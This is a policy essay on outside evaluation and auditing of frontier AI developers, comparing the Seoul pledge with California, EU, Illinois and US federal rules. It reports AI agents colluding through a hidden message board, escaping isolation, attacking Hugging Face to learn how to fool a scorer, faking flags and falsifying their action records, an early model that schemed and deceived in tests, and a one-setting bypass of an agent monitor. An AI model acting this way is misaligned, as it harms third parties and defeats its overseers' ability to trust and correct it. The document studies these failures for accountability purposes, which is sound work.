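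The low level matters most when a company has a reason to mislead. If a developer left a bad test result out of the records it handed over, an AAL-1 reviewer might never know. A clean AAL-1 report means only that the reviewer found no problem in the available evidence.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. A finding about a company's monitoring might depend on the permissions its agents had that week, and would expire if those permissions changed. They propose a body to accredit auditors, and rules to stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. Some of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from more auditing. Their recommendations should be examined carefully for that reason, but they also have the most experience of how little access outsiders usually get.

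### Evaluators inside the company

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An agent could avoid it by changing a single setting so that its activity was labelled as something else.

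METR said the flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An assessor with only API access could have tested the model for months without finding it. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

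#### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in September that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators with ongoing access. He said they were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices, which is close to what Paragraph VIII calls adherence. Altman then promised similar access at OpenAI, and both companies had chosen their first embedded evaluators by November. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but did not invite evaluators in.

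#### What a good arrangement would include

Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with how a company monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work. If evaluators asked for more, the company would have to provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

Under the proposal, the evaluators would stay continuously, because a company's systems can change soon after a short visit ends. It cites US banking, where a federal regulator keeps staff on site at the largest banks, and US nuclear power, where at least two resident inspectors work at each plant. Evaluators at AI companies would publish a detailed report at least quarterly, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. Serious concerns would go to the board or a similar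 body, and a named senior employee would be responsible for the response.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR fits this design fairly well, in both access and freedom to publish. OpenAI's pilot fits less well, because Transluce and Apollo have fixed terms and OpenAI keeps more control over what they see and publish. The pilot does follow the design in sending Transluce's full results to a board committee.

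#### Objections from both sides

Companies have reason to worry about what evaluators will learn by accident. An evaluator working in the office may overhear a conversation about an unreleased product and later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, separate work areas and a waiting period before an evaluator can work for a rival. Some senior American bank examiners must already wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

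Companies that invite outside evaluators in also take a legal risk, because courts can order them to hand over the findings, as one did with a consultant's report on a breach at Capital One. While the scheme is voluntary, more secretive competitors can avoid this risk by not taking part. The authors accept that companies will largely have to live with it, since evaluators who could never find anything embarrassing would be of little use.

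For the public, the bigger worry is that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become too sympathetic to them. One suggestion is that colleagues who work elsewhere regularly review the evaluators' findings. Qualified people are also scarce, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If it made the same mistake at both, nobody else might be in a position to notice.

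Embedded evaluators would have much of what a compliance reviewer needs, including staff to question and internal records to check against the framework. At Larkmoor, they could compare the test report with the access logs and find the 17-day breach. But METR already tests Anthropic's models and reviews its risk reports, and it depends on Anthropic for access. An accounting firm with technical advisers from another organisation would be a more independent choice for Anthropic's yearly compliance review.

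## Have laws replaced the pledge?

Laws now cover part of Paragraph VIII for the largest developers. Since January 2026, California has required them to report how much outsiders were involved in assessing each new model's risks. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly outside audit of whether they follow their safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest on outside testing, but signing it is optional. The US federal measures of 2026 are all voluntary.

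The table compares Paragraph VIII with three laws and one executive order. The EU row combines the AI Act, which is binding, with the Code, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act.

| Rule | Who is bound | What they must disclose or do | Must an outsider take part? | Who can see the result | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph VIII | Twenty signatories | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess risks, the framework and adherence | No | Not specified | None | May 2024 |
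| California, SB 53 | Developers with very large models and revenue above $500 million | Describe their use of third parties; report the extent of outside evaluation for each model | No | The public, with redactions | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of the most advanced models on the EU market | Evaluate models and reduce their risks | Under the Code, yes, with two exceptions | The EU's AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
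| Illinois, SB 315 | Same size limits as California | As in California, plus a yearly compliance audit | Yes | The public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Act January 2027; audits January 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Developers may give the government early access | Only if the developer volunteers | The government | None | Order June 2026; framework August 2026 |

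### California requires a report, not an assessor

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the later law that most closely resembles Paragraph VIII. It applies in full to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if the company and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Two of the law's provisions, both in section 22757.12, deal with outsiders. Under subdivision (a)(5), the company's published framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Under subdivision (c)(2)(C), the company must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing each new or substantially modified model. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious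 injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

Under California's frontier AI disclosure law, a developer can still answer that it used no third-party evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the duty as covering such evaluators "if any", which gives developers the same option as the words "if at all" in the Seoul pledge.

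The law sets the deadline that Paragraph VIII lacks. A developer must publish its report no later than the day it deploys the model, and deploying means making the model available to anyone outside the company for use. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been too late under this rule, and calling the release "experimental" would not have exempted it. Providing a model to an assessor doesn't count as deployment, so the rule gives companies no reason to avoid early testing.

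Developers can put the report in a system card. Anthropic's summary line on Claude Opus 5.5 says that external testing was "consistent with" its own finding. On its own, that line would poorly describe the extent of outside involvement, because it omits how much time METR had and what METR did not assess. But the statute doesn't define "extent", so a developer that gave only the evaluator's name and the subject of the evaluation could argue that it had complied.

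The California Legislature also allows developers to redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can. Paragraph VIII has no such exception. The California law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement with CAISI counts as such a contract and forbids disclosure, the developer could leave that testing out of its report.

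#### When a promise becomes enforceable

Under SB 53, a large developer must comply with its own published framework, and California's Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. A firm promise of outside review therefore becomes enforceable once a company includes it in that framework. This could help where companies already make such promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that writes that it "may" consult outside experts, rather than that it "will", avoids the risk of a penalty for failing to do so.

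OpenAI's two frameworks fit this pattern, since the one it wrote for legal purposes has the weaker wording on outside input. A company's lawyers would have good reason to prefer such wording, though that doesn't prove OpenAI's motive. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may not be able to enforce the yearly compliance review promised in that policy.

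The penalty is also small for these companies. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry such a developer more than the penalty.

According to an analysis from the California Assembly, a committee amended the bill in 2025 to require yearly third-party audits of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits.

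*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that without robust third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This worry is reasonable, because someone reading a company's report can see that a section is missing, but not that a test happened 17 days late. The law does protect employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they report violations to the Attorney General, which makes officials more likely to hear about a hidden breach. But that leaves detection to individual employees, who may not want to risk their careers.

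### The EU asks for outside evaluators

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and to reduce that risk. These are models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 doesn't require an outsider to carry out the evaluations.

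The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, adds that step and sets out one way of complying with Article 55. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's chairs call it a voluntary tool. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance by other means.

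#### When a company can do without them

A company that follows the Code has independent external evaluators test a model before it goes on the market, in addition to running its own tests. The company can skip the external tests for a particular risk in two cases.

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model must have been through the full assessment, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk, and must create no materially different danger.
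- The company looked for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. It must have started early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

A company's new flagship will rarely qualify as similarly safe, because companies usually release flagships when they score higher than earlier models. A company could more easily abuse the exception for failed searches for an evaluator, by setting the qualifications too high or offering poor terms. But this exception is much stricter than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which third parties test a model "when available and feasible". Under the Code, the company must justify the absence of an evaluator to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

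#### What evaluators get

An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. Samwald and colleagues don't rule out the company paying its evaluator, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from a single developer would struggle to meet that definition.

Evaluators should also get adequate access, including the raw chain of thought and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time to design, run and analyse most tests. METR had half that with Opus 5.5, and Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 12 calendar days before the release. Neither case proves a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

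After releasing a model, the company gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one. The access includes the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can't take legal action against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. University researchers could gain a lot from this because it goes well beyond the small API credits that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered them, but the company writes the criteria for selecting evaluators.

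#### The Code and Paragraph VIII

One passage of the Code closely resembles Paragraph VIII. It requires a company's framework to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from external actors, including governments, influences decisions to develop, release or use a model. This goes further than the Seoul text in one way, because a company must explain how outsiders affect the decision, not only how they take part in the assessment.

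The Code also has companies assess the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it at least once a year after a model goes on the market. These are the second and third items in Paragraph VIII of the pledge, but companies can do both assessments themselves. The Code mentions external assurance on adequacy only "as appropriate".

Most of this information goes to the AI Office, which receives the framework and a detailed report on each model, redacted only where national security law requires it. Companies publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A European reader may therefore learn less from what a company publishes under the Code than from a report it publishes for California.

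#### The Commission can test models itself

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information the company has provided isn't enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code, and it can fine a company that refuses.

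UK AISI has never had a legal right of access to models, so Britain could only lobby when the White House tried to delay AISI's access. The European Commission could back a request for access with a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. But its powers concern models that companies place on the EU market, so they don't guarantee a month of testing before every release, and a company could avoid them by keeping a model out of the EU.

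### Illinois will require audits

Illinois has gone further than any other US state on adherence by requiring independent audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect in January 2027, requires independent audits.

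The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies both of California's provisions on third parties almost word for word. It also requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the section on safety frameworks. That section obliges developers to follow their own frameworks, so the audit should cover whether they do.

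The auditor and the company can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety, and must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company can require auditors to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

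The auditor's report must say whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Anthropic's voluntary yearly review has no such requirement.

In Larkmoor's case, an Illinois auditor could ask for the access logs, find the 17-day breach and record it in a public report. The auditor would still have to decide whether 17 days was a "material" deviation, and Larkmoor could redact details it thought would reveal a trade secret.

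The audit has other limits. The company chooses and pays its auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. State officials are entitled only to the redacted report, which makes it harder for them to tell whether the company removed too much. A bad audit result doesn't stop a release, although the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company broke its framework. The audit also doesn't assess whether the framework is adequate, so if Larkmoor's framework allowed staff to use a model for six months before anyone tested it, the auditor could report full compliance.

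Congress could create a federal alternative, but Illinois would accept one in place of its own law only if it required equivalent independent audits.

### The federal government relies on volunteers

The White House came close to requiring government tests in May 2026. A draft executive order would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Trump rejected it on 21 May because he thought it might weaken America's advantage in AI, The Next Web reported, and on 2 June he signed a much narrower order, Executive Order 14409.

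Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The text in the Federal Register provides for a framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and help choose those partners. A White House official said the framework was ready by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

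None of this can be enforced against a developer. The White House says in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that the order authorises no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permits for AI models. A company can refuse to take part, or take part for some models and not others.

The NSA can draw on secret knowledge of real attacks, but nobody outside government checks its work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, since they don't depend on AI developers for money. This would give the government a second opinion without exposing secrets, but the public would learn little more.

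The earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had a similar problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that they didn't provide for public transparency about testing.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. All six companies are Seoul signatories, so they have now promised an outside check, whereas Paragraph VIII committed them only to give an explanation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so a company could fail to appoint an auditor without breaking the law, at least until the Illinois audits begin.

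### Which signatories do the laws miss?

Whether the state laws apply to a company depends on how much computing power it has used for training, and many companies don't publish that figure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI almost certainly qualify. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have the revenue, but may or may not have trained a large enough model. From 2027 Illinois will publish a list of large developers that have filed the disclosure statements it requires, which should settle some of these cases.

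EU law covers smaller models and companies than the state laws do, because its computing threshold is lower and it has no revenue threshold. Mistral AI, which is based in France, is the signatory most likely to fall under EU law but not the state laws. EU law could also cover Cohere, MiniMax and Zhipu AI if they offer a sufficiently advanced model in Europe.

The signatories most likely to be outside all these American and European rules are 01.AI, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute. This is an estimate, and one large training run could bring a company with enough revenue or customers in Europe under the rules. Five of the eight had published no frontier safety framework by METR's count, so most of the companies that the laws probably don't cover had also done little to keep the Seoul commitments.

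Paragraph VIII may not apply to all eight either. It covers only frontier models, and a company whose models are too small for the laws could often say that they are also too weak for the pledge. The exception is a company that catches up using less computing power. Suppose Larkmoor trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, has revenue of $300 million and sells nothing in Europe. Neither state's rules on third parties would apply, nor would the AI Act. If the model matched the best in the world, a signatory in Larkmoor's position would still owe the public an explanation under Paragraph VIII, because the pledge covers models based on their capabilities, not the computing power used to train them.

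For companies covered by the laws, Paragraph VIII still adds a duty to explain who, if anyone, outside the company judges its framework. California's provisions concern catastrophic risks and safeguards, the Illinois audit concerns compliance, and the Code allows a company to assess its own framework. Paragraph VIII is also the only one of these texts that says a company should explain publicly whether civil society and ordinary people have any part in assessing its risks, its framework and its compliance with that framework.

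## Did outside involvement hold the companies to account?

Outside involvement held the companies to account only weakly. Outsiders found faults that companies then fixed, and some published criticism of a company's reasoning. But the company usually decided who could question it and about what, and no assessor could overrule its decision to release a model. OpenAI gave outsiders unusually deep access after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour and left out how OpenAI had handled the incident.

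### Four tests of accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, set out a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A company that posts a system card has been transparent, but nobody in particular can make it answer a follow-up question.

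The definition gives four tests for any outsider:

1. Does the company have to explain its conduct to this outsider?
2. Can the outsider ask questions and get answers?
3. Can the outsider reach its own judgement and make it known?
4. Could the company face consequences if the judgement is bad?

"Conduct" means what the company did, such as deciding to release a model with a particular hacking score. The score itself describes the model, so it isn't conduct. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity, so an outsider can pass the fourth test without the power to stop a release.

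Suppose Larkmoor, the invented developer, asks a professor to review its biology test. She says the questions are too easy, and Larkmoor writes harder ones. Her advice improves the test, but it doesn't make Larkmoor accountable to her, because the company could have ignored it without consequence.

The table applies the tests to four kinds of outsider as things stood in late 2026.

| Outsider | Must the company explain its conduct? | Can the outsider question it? | Can the outsider judge it? | Could the company face consequences? |
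|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | No, the agreements are voluntary | Partly, mainly by testing models | Partly: UK AISI publishes findings on models, CAISI now rarely does | Informal only |
| Private assessors | Only as far as the company agrees | Partly: a few can interview staff and read records | Often, though many companies can redact or block publication | Informal only |
| Compliance reviewers | Anthropic has promised a review; Illinois will require one from 2028 | Yes, if a review takes place | Yes, but Anthropic has not promised to publish the result | Informal until the Illinois audits begin |
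| The public | No | Only indirectly, through journalists, campaigners and legislators | Yes, from published information | Informal: lost customers or political pressure |

The two government institutes report what they find and leave the decision to the company, and they don't claim to do more. Neither institute certifies models as safe, so they can't fail a model either. UK AISI has said since its launch that it is not a regulator.

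In theory, compliance reviewers are best able to hold the companies to account, but it is unconfirmed whether Anthropic's review has ever taken place. Public pressure has had at least one partial success. After months of it, Google said more about who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, though nobody could require it to.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4. This version schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either publicly or inside the company. Anthropic reported the advice in the system card it published that May, when it released a later version of the model.

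Anthropic said Apollo got its results because the early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever set it up. In many of its scenarios, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal at all costs, which made this fault especially visible. Anthropic had found similar problems in its own tests and had since trained the model to resist such instructions. It was confident that this training also fixed the problems Apollo had found, but it did not repeat Apollo's tests on the newer version.

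Apollo reached an independent judgement, and Anthropic published it with a reply, which is more than most outside testers have got. Whether Apollo's judgement affected the release is harder to establish. Anthropic did not release the version that Apollo had warned about, but companies often replace early versions anyway, and Anthropic already knew about the fault. Another round of Apollo's tests would have been good evidence on whether the fix worked, but there wasn't one, so Anthropic assessed the fix itself.

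### What the government institutes found

The institutes' best-documented effect has been to get developers to fix particular weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues note that pre-deployment tests by UK AISI and CAISI found safety issues that developers fixed before release. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described some of the institutes' work on their products. The institutes had found ways round both companies' safeguards, and flaws that could have let an attacker take control of an OpenAI agent while it was working for a user. The companies said they had fixed the flaws and strengthened the safeguards.

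These accounts are credible, since a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product, but the companies could choose which findings to describe. The repairs were also much cheaper than a cancelled launch. Fixing a flaw in a few days shows that a company listens to useful advice, but not what it would do if an institute thought the whole model was too dangerous.

The 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less encouraging. US AISI got past most of the model's refusals, and Anthropic released it anyway after seeing the institutes' initial findings. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued that in any other industry a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and later versions would be significantly delayed.

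The group is right that the finding had no visible effect on the release. Its comparison is weaker because it assumes that the model had failed a test, when the institutes had set no pass mark. Other models had the same weakness, so holding back this one while similar ones stayed on sale would have removed little risk. That is a good reason for Anthropic's decision to release it, but it also means that the institutes' report contained no standard for judging that decision.

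### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that each required an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they instead used Artifactory, a store of software packages on the company's network, to leave one another messages and reach the internet. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

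On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, said so publicly the next day, and agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July. The investigators' 91-page report and OpenAI's 37-page report both appeared on 26 August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

#### What the investigators could see

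*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and they substantially revised their report each time.

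The return visits mattered because the first evidence was incomplete. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, partly overlapping with the first set. The investigators randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

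They also received about 1.2 million entries from the board, read the agents' raw reasoning and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

The investigators also could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that the other 5% of the attackers had run on. The analysis agents made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and could conceivably have lied. The investigators checked what they could and said that these problems made them less confident.

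#### What they found

About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and "recruiters" persuaded agents that were running out of budget to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task without solving it. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the flag.

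Agents also falsified the record in about 7% of the transcripts, appearing to run one command while actually running another. All the examples the investigators found were small trials, but they said they could have missed subtler ones.

In its own post, OpenAI called agents' attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It also described the agents' concern about the scorer, so the two accounts overlap. But many press reports had presented the attack as a search for exam answers, and anyone who read only the start of OpenAI's post could easily have thought the same. The second account, published the same day, corrected that impression.

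#### What they could not ask

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The table compares their subjects with those outside the investigation.

| Included | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Which models took part and what instructions they had | Whether the incident was part of a wider pattern |
| What the agents did and how they reasoned | How training had produced the behaviour |
| Whether they hid their actions or worked together | Whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances |
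| Whether ExploitGym had contributed | How well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes worked |

OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym and set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the messages that agents had been leaving in Artifactory since May, and the administrator access they had gained to one of OpenAI's research clusters by 19 July.

The most important gap concerns OpenAI's staff. By the company's own account, an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July did not know the message board existed. Staff rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new one.

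METR and Redwood had no mandate to ask who knew about the board in May, whom they told, or why the tests restarted. These are questions about conduct, which is what Bovens's definition concerns. OpenAI investigated its own response, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped to validate key findings. When OpenAI published its account, it was still reviewing how it had detected and handled the early signals.

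The Decoder reported that METR had called for a broader investigation, with independent researchers looking for root causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address it. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner. On that view, the August report was a sensible first step but could not replace the longer investigation.

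OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators marked one place where it had removed details of how it trained and used the main model. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. These disclosures make the report easier to trust, although readers can't check what OpenAI removed.

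#### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI isolated the main model's weights, delayed some training runs and began building more secure test environments. It also put much more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning. Its technical report says the METR and Redwood assessment informed OpenAI's own analysis.

These were serious measures, but they are weak evidence that the investigators held OpenAI to account. The company presented them as a response to the attack and, separately, to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. The investigators had no role in judging the measures and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The attack would have given OpenAI good reason to improve its safeguards even if nobody outside had written a report. Charnock and colleagues quote the company as saying that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

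### The case that outside involvement worked

Letting outsiders in has made companies safer, and the evidence includes more than minor fixes. METR's first embedded assessment found weaknesses in the system Anthropic used to monitor its own agents, and Charnock and colleagues say the company acted quickly on some of the serious ones. Those flaws might otherwise have gone unfixed until an agent exploited them. OpenAI changed how it tested gpt-oss after outside reviewers criticised its methods.

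Companies also lost some control over what the public read. METR criticised the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion about automated research, and UK AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks that were less flattering than OpenAI's own account. Anthropic and OpenAI could have stopped inviting these assessors, but neither had done so by late 2026.

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers who expect outside review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. Assessors who visit several companies can also spread good practice and notice shared problems that each company has treated as its own. These effects are plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can observe the mistakes that companies avoided.

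A cooperative arrangement can also bring out information that a hostile one would not. Nine OpenAI researchers talked to the Hugging Face investigators during an emergency, and they might well have said less if the investigators could have fined OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum says third-party assessments complement a company's internal processes and governance but do not replace them.

California, Illinois and the EU have since written some of these practices into laws or codes. A practice is easier to require once a few companies have tried it, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the voluntary work led to the laws. The Illinois audits also go well beyond anything the companies promised in Seoul.

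### The case that it failed

No company in the cases above stopped or delayed a release on an outsider's judgement alone. Companies may have postponed launches after private warnings, and the public might not know. The US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals in 2026. That is evidence that a state can restrict a release, but not that a voluntary assessor can.

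The company also usually decided whether to have an assessment at all. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results. OpenAI let investigators in after a very bad result, which counts in its favour, but the attack was already public by then, and OpenAI still set the dates.

An assessor who finds a serious problem may have nowhere to report it if the company does not act. METR's public report on its first embedded assessment at Anthropic describes no formal route METR could have used to raise a concern if the company had refused to fix a weakness. Charnock and colleagues want very serious concerns to go to a government body if a company's senior staff and board fail to deal with them. That would make findings harder to ignore if the body has the power to act.

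Outside assessors could instead publish their findings, but they may need the company's approval. In one of the contract excerpts OpenAI has released, the duty of confidentiality generally ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then the company would probably have replaced the model several times, so a warning would come too late to help anyone decide whether to use it.

Failures in other industries give reason to distrust such arrangements. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns and regulators had deferred too much to the manufacturer's own certification. They also cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to prevent enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients.

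### Can assessors be independent of companies they need?

Dependence on access may be a bigger threat to assessors' independence here than payment, the most familiar threat. METR takes no fee but depends on invitations, and it says this affected how hard it fought some redactions. This is direct evidence that dependence on access can affect what the public reads, but not that METR changed its conclusions. Its reviews of Anthropic contain criticism that a timid assessor would have left out.

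A company can also get a friendlier result by choosing a lenient assessor, without anyone being dishonest. Suppose three honest assessors, who differ only in how cautious they are, have a 20%, 40% and 60% chance of objecting to the release of the same borderline model. The chance of an objection would be 40% if Larkmoor picked an assessor at random, but 20% if it picked the most lenient. If it had to hire all three, and they judged independently, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 81%.

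The figures are invented, but they show why it matters who chooses the assessors. Neither a rule against payment for good results nor a check for conflicts of interest would help in this example. Larkmoor would have to let someone else choose the assessors, or hire assessors with different views and let all of them publish.

Embedded evaluators may also grow too close to the staff they work beside. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators observe a waiting period before changing jobs, rotate between reviews, and disclose conflicts of interest. With rotation, however, each new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning. Excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would probably leave too few assessors.

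Governments could assess the risks themselves, and if they had legal powers of access, they wouldn't depend on invitations from the companies. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold too much power over AI oversight. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing. A public body would set minimum standards for independence and punish negligent auditors.

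This would improve on letting each company write its own terms. It would not remove every conflict of interest, since financial auditors work under public supervision and still struggle with them. UK AISI has a different weakness. Although it doesn't need the companies' money, it depends on them for access to their models, and in 2026 it also needed the White House not to object.

### Where the two sides disagree

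One factual dispute is whether the companies would have found the same faults without help. In Apollo's case, Anthropic had already found a similar problem, but METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic found weaknesses the company did not know about. Another is whether assessors have softened their findings to keep their access. METR's admission about redactions suggests a small effect, but outsiders can't see criticism that an assessor decided not to make.

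Better records would answer part of this question. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, how they plan to do so and what progress they have made. If companies also recorded when each fault first came to light, readers could see how many discoveries were new. A list of rejected recommendations would be even more useful, because it would show what companies do when advice is expensive to follow.

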